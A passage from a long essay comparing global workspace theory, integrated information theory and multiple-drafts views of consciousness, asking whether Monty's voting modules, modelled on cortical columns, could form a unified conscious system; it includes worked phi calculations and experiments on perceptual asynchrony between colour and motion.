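The receiver chooses the bowl, although its own evidence favors the mug and the sender's vote favors the plate. Voting therefore passes a version of the test, because the receiver combines the message with its own evidence. By contrast, He and Wu found that one of the trained workspace models they tested made almost no use of its broadcast, and that another only passed answers on.

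They also report that their results held in a range of other communication designs, including point-to-point messaging. Modules can evidently make good use of each other's messages without a shared workspace. Passing the test therefore shows that a system can do one thing a workspace is supposed to make possible, but not that it has a workspace.

### What the votes leave unselected

In He and Wu's model, the message identifies who has the football, and the receiver uses it to infer where the football is. In Monty, by contrast, a vote concerns which object the sensors are on and where they are on it, and the receiving module can use it only to determine the same things. A vote for "mug" also has no effect on a module that has no hypothesis about mugs.

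This is a serious limitation for a broadcast. Broadcasting information about the mug is useful because the processes that plan, speak and remember do not already have it and can use it in different ways. Voting columns, however, all perform the same task of identifying the object, and their votes leave out the features that the other columns lack.

Voting also decides between rival answers to one question, such as "mug", "bowl" and "can", whereas the competitors in a workspace can all be accurate, such as the mug, the hum, the stiff shoulder and the worry about being late. Evidence about what is in the kitchen can't decide between these, so the workspace has to select what deserves attention now. Voting has no way to do this, and nothing would go wrong if some columns reached a consensus about the mug while others reached one about the hum.

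The closest thing to such a competition in Monty happens in the motor system, which chooses the goal with the highest confidence from those the modules propose and sends it to a sensor. The modules then receive new observations from wherever the sensor goes, but not the goal itself.

A defender of the Thousand Brains Theory could point out that columns in the real cortex also connect to many areas that don't vote. If language and short-term memory have access to the votes, as Hawkins says, then once the columns agree on "mug", that result could reach processes that use it in different ways. Voting would then do part of what a workspace does. The theory would still need to explain how the cortex selects among results, because those processes cannot handle the result of every vote at once.

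Experiments with hidden numbers suggest that the brain can identify something without the person becoming conscious of it. In 1998 Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues showed people a number for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, so briefly that they did not notice it. The participants then judged whether a second, visible number was larger or smaller than 5. They answered faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5, even if one was a digit and the other a written word. Their brains had evidently identified the hidden number and worked out roughly how large it was.

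If columns identify things by voting, they probably reached some agreement about that number, even though the person was unaware of it. This counts against Hawkins's claim that perception is the consensus the columns reach, if he means conscious perception. He could reply that such a brief stimulus produced agreement in only a few columns. He would then have to say how far agreement must spread before it is conscious, and why. Workspace theorists answer that it must spread far enough for many different processes to use the content.

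### The smallest change

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) that some existing language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a way of planning actions, are close to having a workspace. They think that if workspace theory is correct, such agents may already be conscious or might easily become so with a few changes. Monty would need more changes than that to be a plausible candidate for consciousness, but a small change would alter the verdict on its voting.

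Monty could keep its votes and add a second kind of exchange after each step:

1. Every module sends all the others a single number, its bid.
2. Every module finds the highest bid. They all compare the same numbers, so they all identify the same winner (given an agreed rule for ties).
3. Only the winner then sends its message, which contains the object, its pose and the features that the module sensed.
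4. All the modules receive this message, including any that control speech, planning or memory.

No hub is needed, because the modules are already linked all-to-all and each applies the rule for itself. Monty already calculates a confidence value when a module proposes a goal, and this value could serve as the bid. According to Clay and colleagues, Monty's standard message has room for features such as colour or temperature, the sender's identity, and a flag that marks whether other modules should process it. Developers would mainly have to add the rule that only one message goes out at a time.

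With that rule, Monty would have a limited workspace and a genuine broadcast. To make attention depend on the system's state, the bid could include the relevance of the module's content to the previous broadcast:

b = c + β · q

Here *c* is the module's confidence, *q* measures how relevant its content is, and β sets how much relevance counts. A module's bid would also have to fall after each win, or one very confident module could hold the workspace indefinitely.

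He and Wu's method could then show whether the modules used the broadcast. Suppose there are two mugs on a table. A touch module detects that the left one is hot, and a visual module detects that the left one is white and the right one blue. When someone asks for the colour of the hot mug, the system should answer "white". The experimenter then replaces the touch module's message with one from another scene, in which the right mug is hot and red. If the system still answered "white", the visual module had not used the message. "Red" would mean that the message had somehow carried the finished answer, and "blue" would mean that the visual module had combined the message with its own input. Monty cannot attempt this task with its present votes.

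In such a system, voting would still let groups of modules agree quickly on what they are sensing before their conclusions compete for the workspace. The voting would be unconscious, and people would be aware only of the results that won the competition. This nearly reverses Hawkins's view that people consciously perceive only the voting.

A workspace with room for one message would still be too small for access unity, because the person in the kitchen could have access to the mug or the hum but never both at once. Baars, Franklin and Ramsøy estimate that a conscious moment can include one to four unrelated items. If the rule let the top four messages through together, every module could use the mug and the hum jointly, for example to decide to fill the mug and then see to the refrigerator. It is more doubtful that there would also be something it is like to have the two together. Chandaria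 and colleagues note that some philosophers and scientists regard workspace theory as a theory of access alone, while its proponents reply that global availability is central to what people mean by conscious experience.

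## Integrated information theory: one conscious system or many

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory tries to explain why several contents should belong to one experience, a question that global workspace theory leaves open. Its answer depends only on how a system's parts affect one another. Under this theory, a network of voting columns could form one conscious system, many tiny ones, or none, regardless of what the columns agree about.

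### What the theory takes from experience

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, list the properties that they believe every conceivable experience has. One is integration, which means that an experience is unified. Someone who wakes up and sees a white wall and a bed sees the whole scene in one experience, rather than the left half in one and the right half in another. Another is exclusion, which means that an experience has definite borders. This person's experience includes all of the scene in front of them, not only its left side, and leaves out the wall behind their head.

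Albantakis and colleagues argue that nobody can coherently deny integration, because anyone who tries to imagine an experience that isn't unified ends up imagining two experiences, each unified. This argument supports only the unity of each experience, so a person could still have two experiences at once, which Bayne and Chalmers's unity thesis rules out. Integrated information theory allows a brain to contain several conscious systems, as long as they share no units.

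The theory then turns each property of experience into a requirement on physical systems. A conscious system must have causal power over itself, so its present state must depend on its own past and affect its own future. Everything outside the system counts as background. Integration requires that dividing the system in any way would remove some of this causal power. Exclusion requires that when overlapping sets of units meet the other requirements, only the most integrated set is conscious.

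### Cutting a system at its weakest point

The calculation starts from a table that gives the probability of every possible next state for every state the system could be in. From this table one finds s′, the next state that the current state *s* does most to bring about. A partition, θ, then divides the system into parts and replaces the signals entering a part, leaving it, or both, with random noise. The integrated effect information is

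φ<sub>e</sub>(θ) = p(s′ | s) · log<sub>2</sub> [ p(s′ | s) / p<sub>θ</sub>(s′ | s) ],

where p<sub>θ</sub> is the probability after the cut. If the cut makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and φ<sub>e</sub> is zero. A similar formula looks backwards, to the past state c′ that best accounts for the current one:

φ<sub>c</sub>(θ) = p(c′ | s) · log<sub>2</sub> [ p(s | c′) / p<sub>θ</sub>(s | c′) ].

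The smaller of the two values counts, because a system has to be integrated in both directions.

There are many ways to cut a system, and the theory uses the weakest point. Cutting more connections usually does more damage, so each value is first divided by N(θ), the number of possible connections that the cut affects. The minimum partition θ′ is the one with the lowest result, and the system's integrated information is the undivided value for that partition:

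φ<sub>s</sub> = min { φ<sub>c</sub>(θ′), φ<sub>e</sub>(θ′) }.

A network of two units, A and B, shows how this works. Each unit is on or off, and at every step it copies the other's last state with 90% accuracy. If both are on, the probability that both will be on next is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Replacing both connections with noise makes each unit equally likely to be on or off, so the probability falls to 0.25. This cut gives 0.81 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.81/0.25), or 1.37. Cutting only one connection gives 0.69. Both cuts come to 0.69 per connection, and the theory breaks such ties in favour of the larger total. The backward calculation gives the same number, so φ<sub>s</sub> is 1.37 "ibits", the theory's unit for information weighted by probability.

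To find the conscious systems in a larger network, one calculates φ<sub>s</sub> for every possible set of units. The set with the highest value is a complex, and every set that overlaps it is excluded. The search then continues among the remaining units. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a network of eight units and found three complexes: a single unit with a strong connection to itself (0.49), a ring of five (0.12) and a noisy pair (0.06). The single unit's higher value did not exclude the ring, because the two shared no units. The ring scored well only when complete, because any set of four or fewer of its units included one that could be cut off without breaking a strong connection.

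### A revision that penalises certainty

Tononi's group has since changed the formula. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system whose next state is certain has no alternatives, so its present state cannot make a difference to itself. They add a second quantity, differentiation, which on the effect side is

−log<sub>2</sub> p(s′ | s).

Differentiation is zero when s′ is certain and rises as s′ becomes less likely. The new φ<sub>s</sub> can't exceed either differentiation or the system's specification, p(s′ | s) · log<sub>2</sub>[p(s′ | s)/q], where *q* is the probability of s′ averaged over all the states the system might have been in. Completely random systems therefore score zero as well.

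The pair that copies with 90% accuracy has a differentiation of 0.30, so its φ<sub>s</sub> falls from 1.37 to 0.30. Two units that copied each other perfectly would have a φ<sub>s</sub> of 2 ibits under version 4.0 and zero under the revision. For a single unit that tends to keep its own state, φ<sub>s</sub> is highest, at 0.427, when the unit keeps that state 74.4% of the time.

### When each column is its own complex

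Columns have denser connections within them than between them. One of Marshall and colleagues' examples has the same arrangement in a network of four noisy units, paired A with B and C with D. Each unit receives a connection of strength 0.4 from its partner, 0.15 from each unit in the other pair, and 0.3 from itself. When all four units are off, the minimum partition runs between the pairs, and φ<sub>s</sub> for the whole network is 0.148.

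To learn whether the network is one complex or two, one also needs the value for a pair by itself. With the other pair held off, the same formulas give 0.235. Either pair is therefore more integrated than the whole, and the network contains two complexes. But a small shift in the connections reverses this, as the second row shows. (Only the 0.148 is a published value. The others follow from the formulas of 2023.)

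| Connection within a pair | Each connection between pairs | φ<sub>s</sub> of one pair | φ<sub>s</sub> of all four | Complexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.235 | 0.148 | Two |
| 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.184 | One |

In the second row, the two units of the other pair together affect each unit as strongly as its partner does. If the pairs were columns, this change would replace two tiny subjects with a single larger one. No unit represents anything new, and the same units are connected as before.

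If a column's next state depends mostly on its own neurons and only slightly on votes, each column will have a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than the network. The brain would then contain about 150,000 small experiences of a mug and no experience belonging to the whole person. If the columns affect one another strongly enough, the network can be the complex, and then, by the exclusion postulate, no column has an experience of its own.

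However, dense wiring inside a column does not always count against the larger system. The units in the calculation can be groups of neurons rather than single neurons, and the theory uses whichever scale gives the highest φ<sub>s</sub>. To qualify as a unit, a group must be more integrated than any system made from its own parts, but it may be less integrated than the larger system to which it belongs. A tightly wired column might therefore be a good unit in a complex of many columns. Small changes can alter the choice of scale. In an example from Mayner and colleagues, two units that approximate a logical AND are better treated as one large unit when their error rate is above 9.6%, and as two small units when it is below.

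Tononi and his colleagues expect a large complex in the cortex. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes much of the cortex, especially towards the back, as a dense three-dimensional lattice of specialised units, and proposes that some regions there form the brain's main complex. The long-range connections that carry votes might help hold such a complex together, but so would every other connection through which one column affects another.

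### Six units wired in different ways

The 2023 paper compares five networks of six noisy units. The networks are in the same state but have different connections. While φ<sub>s</sub> determines which units form one system, a second measure, Φ, is supposed to measure how much consciousness that system has. Φ is the sum of the integrated information in the system's distinctions and relations. A distinction is a cause and an effect that some subset of the units specifies together. A relation exists where distinctions overlap by specifying the same state for the same units.

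| Network | Complexes | Published values |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck: one unit links all the others | One pair and four single units | Low Φ |
| Modular: three tight pairs with weak links between them | Three pairs | Two or three distinctions and at most five relations in each pair |
| Cycle: each unit copies the one before it | All six units | φ<sub>s</sub> 1.74, Φ 7.65 |
| Lattice: units with varied, overlapping connections | All six units | 27 distinctions, over 1.5 million relations, Φ 11,452 |
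| Lattice with slightly altered connections | Four units, with the other two in a second complex | φ<sub>s</sub> 0.27 for the four, 0.15 for all six |

The modular network shows how voting columns might fail to form a single complex. Every pair in the network has a route to every other pair, but the links between pairs are so weak that each pair forms a separate complex. The 2023 paper compares this network to the cerebellum, a highly modular structure at the back of the brain that has several times as many neurons as the cortex but apparently contributes nothing to consciousness.

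The cycle is fully integrated, but each unit specifies a cause and an effect only by itself, so the network has few distinctions and relations. Making the cycle longer would leave φ<sub>s</sub> unchanged. If columns merely passed a neighbour's conclusion around a ring, they could form one complex with almost no experience.

In the lattice, by contrast, units do different jobs and have partly shared inputs and outputs. Of the 63 possible subsets of units, 27 specify a distinction, and these overlap in a huge number of ways. Columns that have learned different models from overlapping patches of skin or retina might resemble this network more than the modular one, if they influence each other strongly enough. The result also holds under the 2025 revision, where Mayner and colleagues found that all six units of the lattice stay together unless they are very noisy, in which case the network breaks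 into pairs.

The altered lattice shows how strict exclusion is. Two of the six units take no part in the main complex's experience, because the other four have a slightly higher φ<sub>s</sub> without them. An outside observer would probably still call all six units one system, since they interact a great deal and φ<sub>s</sub> for the whole is above zero.

The theory also explains binding through distinctions and relations rather than agreement. When some units specify that a surface is white and others that it is warm, these contents are bound only if the units belong to the same complex and their causes or effects overlap. Two columns in different complexes would not bind the white to the warmth, even if both had settled on "mug".

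### Why no hub or broadcast is needed

In the bottleneck network, one unit is a hub. Many different states of the outer units lead to the same state of the hub, so the network's present state gives little information about its past. Tononi and his colleagues call this degeneracy. It lowers φ<sub>s</sub> for large sets of units, so the network divides into small complexes. A brain's hubs are less vulnerable to this than a single on-off unit, because they have many parallel connections. Still, voting's lack of a centre, which counted against it in some versions of workspace theory, is no disadvantage under integrated information theory and may even help.

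The theory also doesn't require units to broadcast anything. Its formulas depend on what would happen if the units were in other states, so a unit can contribute without sending a signal. The 2023 paper illustrates this with a network of five units, A to E, which has a Φ of 22.26 when E is on. If E is off but could have been on, all five units remain in the complex, which still has 23 distinctions. If something locks E off, the complex shrinks to four units and 14 distinctions, and Φ falls to 3.35.

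According to integrated information theory, a column that has no evidence about a mug and stays inactive can still be part of a person's experience of the mug if it is able to vote, but a column disconnected by injury cannot. The theory even implies that a working but almost inactive cortex could have an experience, perhaps of empty space. According to workspace theory, such a cortex would have no content to become conscious.

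### Why agreement does not measure integration

The two copying units show that agreement differs from integration. When both are on, φ<sub>s</sub> is 1.37. When A is on and B is off, they disagree, and each will probably take the other's state at the next step. The probabilities in the formula are the same in both cases, so φ<sub>s</sub> is again 1.37. If the units are instead unconnected and both copy the same external switch without error, they always agree, but their integrated information is zero because there is no connection between them to cut.

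Agreement can reduce integration. In a network of three units, for example, each unit might adopt whatever state the majority of the three had at the previous step. If all three are on and noise replaces the signals that one unit sends to the others, the other two are still a majority, so every unit stays on. Because this cut makes no difference, φ<sub>s</sub> is exactly zero, even though the network's vote is unanimous and stable.

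Real columns are noisy and don't follow a simple majority, so their integrated information would not be exactly zero. But the example shows a conflict between robustness and integration, both of which people might want from voting. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui valued that their network's recognition did not depend on any one input. The more expendable each vote is, the less a cut through the votes matters, and the lower φ<sub>s</sub> tends to be. A similar problem arises if many columns do the same job. When Marshall and colleagues gave one of four units the same function as another, the information that the network's state specified about its past fell from 4 to 1.5 ibits.

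### The machine beneath the algorithm

The discussion so far concerns physical units that affect one another directly. Monty's modules are instead parts of a program, and programs play no role in integrated information theory. *Integrated information theory* (2026), an assessment of the theory, calls it "canonically non-computational" and stresses that the algorithm for calculating phi is only a tool for researchers.

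The 2023 paper supports this separation with three circuits that do the same thing but are connected differently. Each has three on-off units, works like a toll gate that opens after eight coins, and passes through an equivalent sequence of eight internal states. Two of the circuits are each a single complex with a φ<sub>s</sub> of 2, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other only 3.64. In the third, signals pass from one unit to the other two and never return, so φ<sub>s</sub> is zero and the circuit splits into three complexes.

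Graham Findlay and colleagues extended the argument in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They designed a very small stored-program computer out of simple on-off units and had it simulate another small network. The computer reproduced everything the network did, but by the theory's measures, the network formed a single complex while the computer broke up into many small ones. This result did not depend on the simulated network's function, so a different program would not have changed it.

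An earlier paper, *Consciousness* (2014), had predicted this for ordinary computers, on the grounds that each digital component has few inputs and outputs. It compares a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend the space around the machine. The comparison will not persuade everyone, because a simulated calculator really does add. Functionalists and Tononi disagree about whether consciousness is more like gravity or more like addition. As *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out, functionalism about consciousness must be false if Tononi's theory is true.

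If Findlay and colleagues are right, Monty on a conventional processor is not one conscious system, however well its modules vote. The 56 one-way connections in an eight-module system exist only in the code, while the machine runs that code by having a processor read numbers from memory, change them and write them back. The memory that holds a module's scores probably does not count as a single large unit, because such a unit has to be more integrated than anything inside it, and the memory cells affect one another only through the processor. Giving each module its own processor would produce eight fragmented machines instead of one.

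The verdict might be different for another kind of chip. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were close enough to that of a natural brain. Neuromorphic chips, which have physical units modelled on neurons, are the obvious candidates, but not all of them are sure to have such a structure. Some use one circuit to update many model neurons in turn and carry signals over shared wires, so they have many of the features that count against an ordinary processor.

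A chip that gave every neuron and every voting connection its own circuit would avoid that problem. But eight densely wired modules joined by weak voting links could still be eight complexes, the same problem that arises for columns. Engineers could strengthen the links until the whole chip was the most integrated system. This would probably change how the modules voted, and perhaps make them worse at recognising mugs, because each would be more easily affected by the others' mistakes.

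The 2025 revision adds another condition. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) uses the revised measure and observes that a deterministic system can be highly sensitive to cuts and still have zero differentiation. Digital engineers try to make components as predictable as possible, so a chip built to that standard would score close to zero however it was wired. Neurons are less predictable, at least when other parts of the brain disturb them.

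### Conscious grids

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the best-known objection in a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*. He argued that there is no limit to how much integrated information, or phi, a very simple network can have. For example, a large enough square grid of XOR gates, which switch on when their two inputs differ, would have more phi than a human brain, although it does nothing that anyone would call thinking. Aaronson concluded that phi does not measure consciousness.

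Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious. He pointed out that parts of the visual cortex are arranged like grids, and asked readers to consider what it is like to stare at a blank wall. The experience involves no thought and almost no activity, but it has a rich structure, because every spot on the wall lies in some direction and at some distance from every other. Tononi's group has since developed this into an account of why space feels extended.

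This reply is consistent, but it dismisses an ordinary judgement about consciousness. Much of the theory's support comes from matching such judgements, such as that people are conscious when awake and not in dreamless sleep, or that the cerebellum adds nothing to consciousness. Aaronson complained that a theory can't rely on these judgements when they agree with it and dismiss them when they don't. Tononi has a partial answer, since judgements about sleep and brain damage rest on what people report, and nobody has a report from a grid. The judgement about grids is therefore weaker evidence, but this gives no positive reason to think that grids have experiences.

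The revision of 2025 changes the numbers in this dispute. A grid of perfectly reliable gates now scores zero. For noisy gates there is a ceiling. The current state of *n* on-off units can raise the probability of a next state to at most 2<sup>n</sup> times its average, so specification is at most n · p, where *p* is the probability of that next state. Since differentiation is −log<sub>2</sub> p,

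φ<sub>s</sub> ≤ min { n · p, −log<sub>2</sub> p }.

One of these rises with *p* and the other falls, so the limit is highest where they are equal, at about 7 ibits for a thousand units and about 16 for a million. A grid's size alone can therefore no longer give it a vast φ<sub>s</sub>. But the theory measures the amount of consciousness by Φ, which this limit does not apply to. A lattice of six units already had a Φ of more than 11,000, so Aaronson could restate his objection in terms of Φ without weakening it much.

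### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues published a different kind of objection, based on the fact that a network with loops can be "unfolded" into one without any. For example, an eight-module Monty that runs for 30 steps could become 240 modules in 30 layers. Each layer would take in one step's observations and the previous layer's votes, then pass its own votes forward. The unfolded system would give the same answers, but no signal would return to where it came from, so its φ<sub>s</sub> would be zero.

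Tononi and his colleagues agree with all of this. The 2023 paper states that a system without loops can reproduce any behaviour of a conscious system with loops but would experience nothing. Doerig and colleagues argue that the theory therefore cannot be tested scientifically, because experiments on consciousness ultimately depend on what subjects say or do. If a person and their unfolded counterpart say and do the same things, no experiment could confirm that one is conscious and the other is not. Researchers also cannot settle the matter by looking for loops in the brain, because they are trying to find out whether loops matter.

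*What we are is more than what we do* gives the theory's basic reply, that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing". People know their own experience directly, so researchers can start a theory from it, test the theory on human brains, and extend it to systems that can't be tested in the same way, much as scientists draw conclusions about the interior of a star without observing it. But evidence from human brains could equally fit a theory that attributes consciousness to loops and one that attributes it to what the loops do, because in people the two always occur together.

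Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argued in 2021 that the problem is more widespread. Some substituted system will always contradict a theory whose predictions can change while a subject's reports stay the same, but no experiment can contradict a theory whose predictions depend strictly on those reports. Functionalist theories are closer to the second case, so the unfolding argument gives less reason to prefer them than it first appears. The question about Monty remains difficult, because two machines could exchange equivalent votes about a mug, step by step, and behave identically, yet one would be unified and the other not according to integrated information theory.

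### A quantity that nobody can calculate

Nobody can compute φ<sub>s</sub> for a system of realistic size. Eight units form 255 possible sets, and the full set alone has about 680,000 ways to divide it into parts and choose which side of each part to cut. If each of Hawkins's 150,000 columns were a single on-off unit, the number of possible sets would have more than 45,000 digits. A researcher would also have to put the system into every possible state to see what followed, and repeat the analysis at every scale from molecules to brain regions.

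Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano raised a more basic problem in 2019, arguing that phi is not well defined for physical systems in general. The calculation assumes a finite set of separate units that change in steps, and a physical system may not have such a set. The definition has also kept changing. The six-unit lattice had 24 distinctions and a Φ of 6,747 in the 2022 preprint, but 27 distinctions and a Φ of 11,452 in the published version.

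Defenders answer that a quantity can be real without being computable in practice. They are developing approximations and upper limits, and some of the theory's predictions can be tested without calculating phi, as in the Cogitate experiment. Researchers have also used simpler measures inspired by the theory to distinguish conscious from unconscious people, with considerable success. These measures indicate how complex and widespread the brain's activity is, but they do not compare φ<sub>s</sub> for a single column with φ<sub>s</sub> for the network around it. That comparison would decide whether voting columns form one subject or many.

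## Views that do not require a single perspective

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think a brain may never assemble a single perspective. In their view, workspace theorists are wrong to look for a broadcast that makes many processes share a content, and Tononi is wrong to look for a causal structure that makes many units one system. If these critics are right, it may not matter that voting leaves a mug's whiteness in one module and its warmth in another.

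### Multiple drafts

Dennett developed his alternative with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne, and in a 1992 paper they attacked a picture of the mind they called the Cartesian Theater. In this picture, the results of all the senses come together at some place in the brain, and a person becomes conscious of them when they arrive. Descartes thought the place was the pineal gland. Hardly anyone believes that now, but Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that scientists still assume something like it when they ask exactly when a person became conscious of a flash or a sound.

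Light travels faster than sound, but the brain takes longer to process it. The two differences cancel out at about ten metres, where people press a button equally quickly for a flash and for a bang. The button press is a single point outside the brain at which to compare the two signals, but there are many possible points inside the brain. If the flash affects speech first but the bang affects memory first, neither order is a better basis for deciding which one the person experienced first.

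An illusion called the cutaneous rabbit shows the difficulty more clearly. A machine taps a person's arm five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. To the person, the taps seem to move up the arm in even steps, leaving the wrist at the second tap. If the machine stops after the first five, the person feels all five at the wrist. The later taps therefore change where the person reports feeling the earlier ones.

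Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that two accounts of the taps predict the same reports, and that nothing else could decide between them. In one, the brain waits for all the taps, edits them and only then makes them conscious. In the other, the person consciously feels the early taps at the wrist, and the brain immediately overwrites the memory. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no fact about which account is true. In their multiple drafts model, many processes interpret the input at once and keep revising one another's results. A question or a need to act will draw out one version, but an earlier or later question might draw out another, and none of these versions is the true record of what the person experienced.

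On Dennett and Kinsbourne's view, contents are unified late, if at all. When someone says "the mug was white and warm", the sentence joins the two contents, but the brain need not have displayed them together beforehand. They accept that the brain has to compare and bind contents, but they think the processes that do so are spread out.

They also distinguish what a signal represents from when it arrives. In their example, a British commander in Calcutta learns of the Battle of New Orleans five days before learning of the peace treaty that preceded it. Because the letters are dated, he can still work out the right order. The same distinction could apply to unity. A brain might represent whiteness and warmth as belonging together without bringing the two representations together, just as the commander can represent the treaty as earlier even though he heard of it later.

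### Voting as drafting

Voting columns suit this model well. Dennett and Kinsbourne hold that once one part of the brain has detected a feature, no master process has to detect it again, and Monty's modules likewise retain what they detect. The two accounts also describe similar ways of reaching agreement. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare the brain to a film editor who slides a soundtrack back and forth until its bangs and slams match those in the pictures. The editor could do this with a Japanese film without knowing any Japanese. Voting modules similarly search for the hypotheses that fit together best, and no module needs to represent the whole scene.

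The result of a question can depend on when and where someone asks it. In this invented example, one module controls speech and another controls a hand:

| Step | Leading hypothesis in the speech module | Leading hypothesis in the hand module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | Can |
| 2 | Mug | Can |
| 3 | Mug | Mug |

At step 2, the system would output "mug" while its hand was still opening to grasp a can. In a larger system, it would look arbitrary to say that recognition happened at step 3, when both modules agreed. Monty ends a trial when two modules have converged, but its developers could have required three. That would move the official moment of recognition without changing anything the modules had done up to then.

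Hawkins's own view fits the model less well. If perception is the consensus the columns reach, then it is settled at a particular moment, even though it has no single location. Dennett and Kinsbourne object to a privileged moment as much as to a privileged place. They would also expect a hypothesis that never won the vote to sometimes influence a person's later behaviour or choice of words.

On these views, a voting system would have to do more than reach agreement. The contents that matter are those that affect speech, memory, emotion and readiness to act. Monty's hypotheses affect where the sensor goes next, but the published tests include little else for them to affect. Closer To Truth's *Dennett's Multiple Drafts Model* describes a version in which a draft becomes "famous" by winning attention and shaping the moment. Voting doesn't make a draft famous in this sense, because it has no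 way to select a mug over a humming refrigerator for attention.

Monty also allows a modest revision of the past. Each hypothesis has its own path across an object, so when the leading hypothesis changes from a bowl to a mug, the sensor's apparent starting point changes too. But Monty's votes contain no times, and its test objects stay still, so it could not represent taps that hop from the wrist to the elbow.

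Many philosophers think Dennett and Kinsbourne explain why people say their experience is unified but not the unity itself. In *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, a chapter of his book, Bayne grants that the case for unity comes largely from introspection. *The Unity of Consciousness* gives several reasons for caution about this evidence. For example, people may be unable to notice disunity, or introspection may itself join experiences that were separate. The second possibility closely resembles Dennett and Kinsbourne's view that asking a question helps create its answer. But if introspection produces a unified experience, a person has one at least while introspecting, and a theory still has to explain it.

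### A delay between colour and motion

The neuroscientist Semir Zeki also rejects a single stream of consciousness, because he thinks colour and motion become conscious at different moments. Dennett and Kinsbourne, by contrast, deny that a content becomes conscious at a definite moment.

Zeki's evidence comes from an experiment with Konstantinos Moutoussis, published as *A direct demonstration of perceptual asynchrony in vision* (1997). Viewers watched a pattern of squares that kept switching between red and green and between upward and downward motion, and reported which colour went with which direction. The two cycles had the same length, but Moutoussis and Zeki varied how far one lagged behind the other.

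They made systematic mistakes. Moutoussis (2012), in *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention*, reports that viewers paired each colour with the motion that had been on the screen about 100 milliseconds earlier. The simplest explanation is that people see colour sooner. If the colour shown at time *t* takes L<sub>c</sub> to reach awareness and motion takes L<sub>m</sub>, then the viewer sees that colour together with the motion shown at

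t − (L<sub>m</sub> − L<sub>c</sub>).

Suppose each colour and each direction lasts 250 milliseconds and the difference in delay is 100. The formula then predicts how much of the upward motion will seem to be red:

| When the pattern turns red | Upward motion that is red on the screen | Upward motion that should look red |
|---|---|---|
| As the upward motion starts | 100% | 60% |
| 100 milliseconds later | 60% | 100% |
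| 125 milliseconds later | 50% | 90% |

The most telling prediction, in the last row, is that viewers should see the upward motion as almost entirely red, even though on the screen it is green half the time and red the other half. The speed of the display also matters. If each state lasted 2.5 seconds, a delay of 100 milliseconds would shift the overlap by only 4%, and few people would notice. If the states change more than about five times a second, people can still identify the colours and directions but can't pair them.

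Later estimates of the delay vary. Zeki (2015), in *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, estimates that people perceive motion about 80 milliseconds after colour, and the orientation of lines about 40 milliseconds after colour. The delay also appears when the colour is on one half of the screen and the motion on the other, so it does not depend on binding features of a single object.

Zeki's explanation starts from the separate areas of visual cortex that specialise in colour (V4) and motion (V5). He argues that activity in each area can become conscious independently of the other, and that no central clock delays the faster one. He and Andreas Bartels called the results "micro-consciousnesses". He also cites people who are blind because of damage to V1 but are sometimes aware of fast movement. Signals can reach V5 by a route that bypasses V1, and the resulting experience is crude but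 apparently conscious.

Zeki thinks that binding happens after perception, outside the visual brain. Moutoussis has considered the bolder idea that nothing binds colour to motion except that the two experiences occur at the same time. On this view, the impression that one person perceives both may be an illusion.

### What the delay measures

Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston offered a different explanation in 2002. In their experiments, people reacted no faster to a change of colour than to a change of direction, although they would be expected to if they saw colour sooner. Nishida and Johnston proposed that the brain marks the times of events and then pairs the wrong marks. A change of colour is easy to mark because the brain can detect it from two moments, one before and one after. A reversal of direction takes three, since the brain must compare two successive movements. When Nishida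 and Johnston made an object jump between positions while its colour changed gradually, the error reversed.

Moutoussis replies that this was a different task, because viewers had to pair a position with the direction in which a colour was changing. Other results also count against the marker account. Derek Arnold and Colin Clifford found that the delay was largest when the two directions of motion were opposite and shrank as the angle between them narrowed, although a change of direction takes three moments to detect whatever the angle. Lo and Zeki (2014), in *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, found that viewers saw a pattern alternating between up and down later than one alternating between up and right, although both had the same timing.

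In *Defense of the brain time view*, Arstila (2015) argues that the reaction times do not refute Moutoussis and Zeki either. An event may produce a quick signal that can trigger a button press and a slower one that people use to judge when the event happened. He does not claim this settles the dispute.

An experiment by Arnold and colleagues makes another explanation, biased guessing, unlikely. If someone watches a red pattern turn one way and a green pattern turn the other, a still red pattern will afterwards seem to turn in the opposite direction to the moving red one. This aftereffect depends on which colours and motions the visual system has associated, and the viewer doesn't have to judge which ones go together. With displays like those of Moutoussis and Zeki, the aftereffects fitted a delay between colour and motion.

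Attention might contribute to the apparent delay between seeing colour and seeing motion. When Alex Holcombe and Patrick Cavanagh briefly flashed a ring around one of several patterns and asked viewers what was inside it, the delay disappeared. Moutoussis objects that the main result came from three people, and that the ring was present for only half a cycle, so viewers often had no earlier colour or motion to mix in.

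The finding that is hardest for Zeki to explain concerns a pattern that changes in both colour and orientation. According to *A paradox of temporal perception revealed by a stimulus oscillating in colour*, people could tell whether the two changes were simultaneous to within about 10 milliseconds. When they had to say which colour went with which orientation, their answers were out by up to 50 milliseconds in favour of colour. The measured timing therefore depended on the question, as Dennett and Kinsbourne would expect. Anyone who thinks each feature becomes conscious at a single moment has to explain why the answers to only one of the questions reflect that moment.

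Even if people see colour before motion, that does not show that they have a separate consciousness of each. The viewers reported that red and upward motion went together, and although this pairing was wrong, they seem to have experienced it as a pair. A single experience can combine features from different times. The delay is therefore weak evidence against phenomenal unity, though it is good evidence that the brain does not wait for its slowest process.

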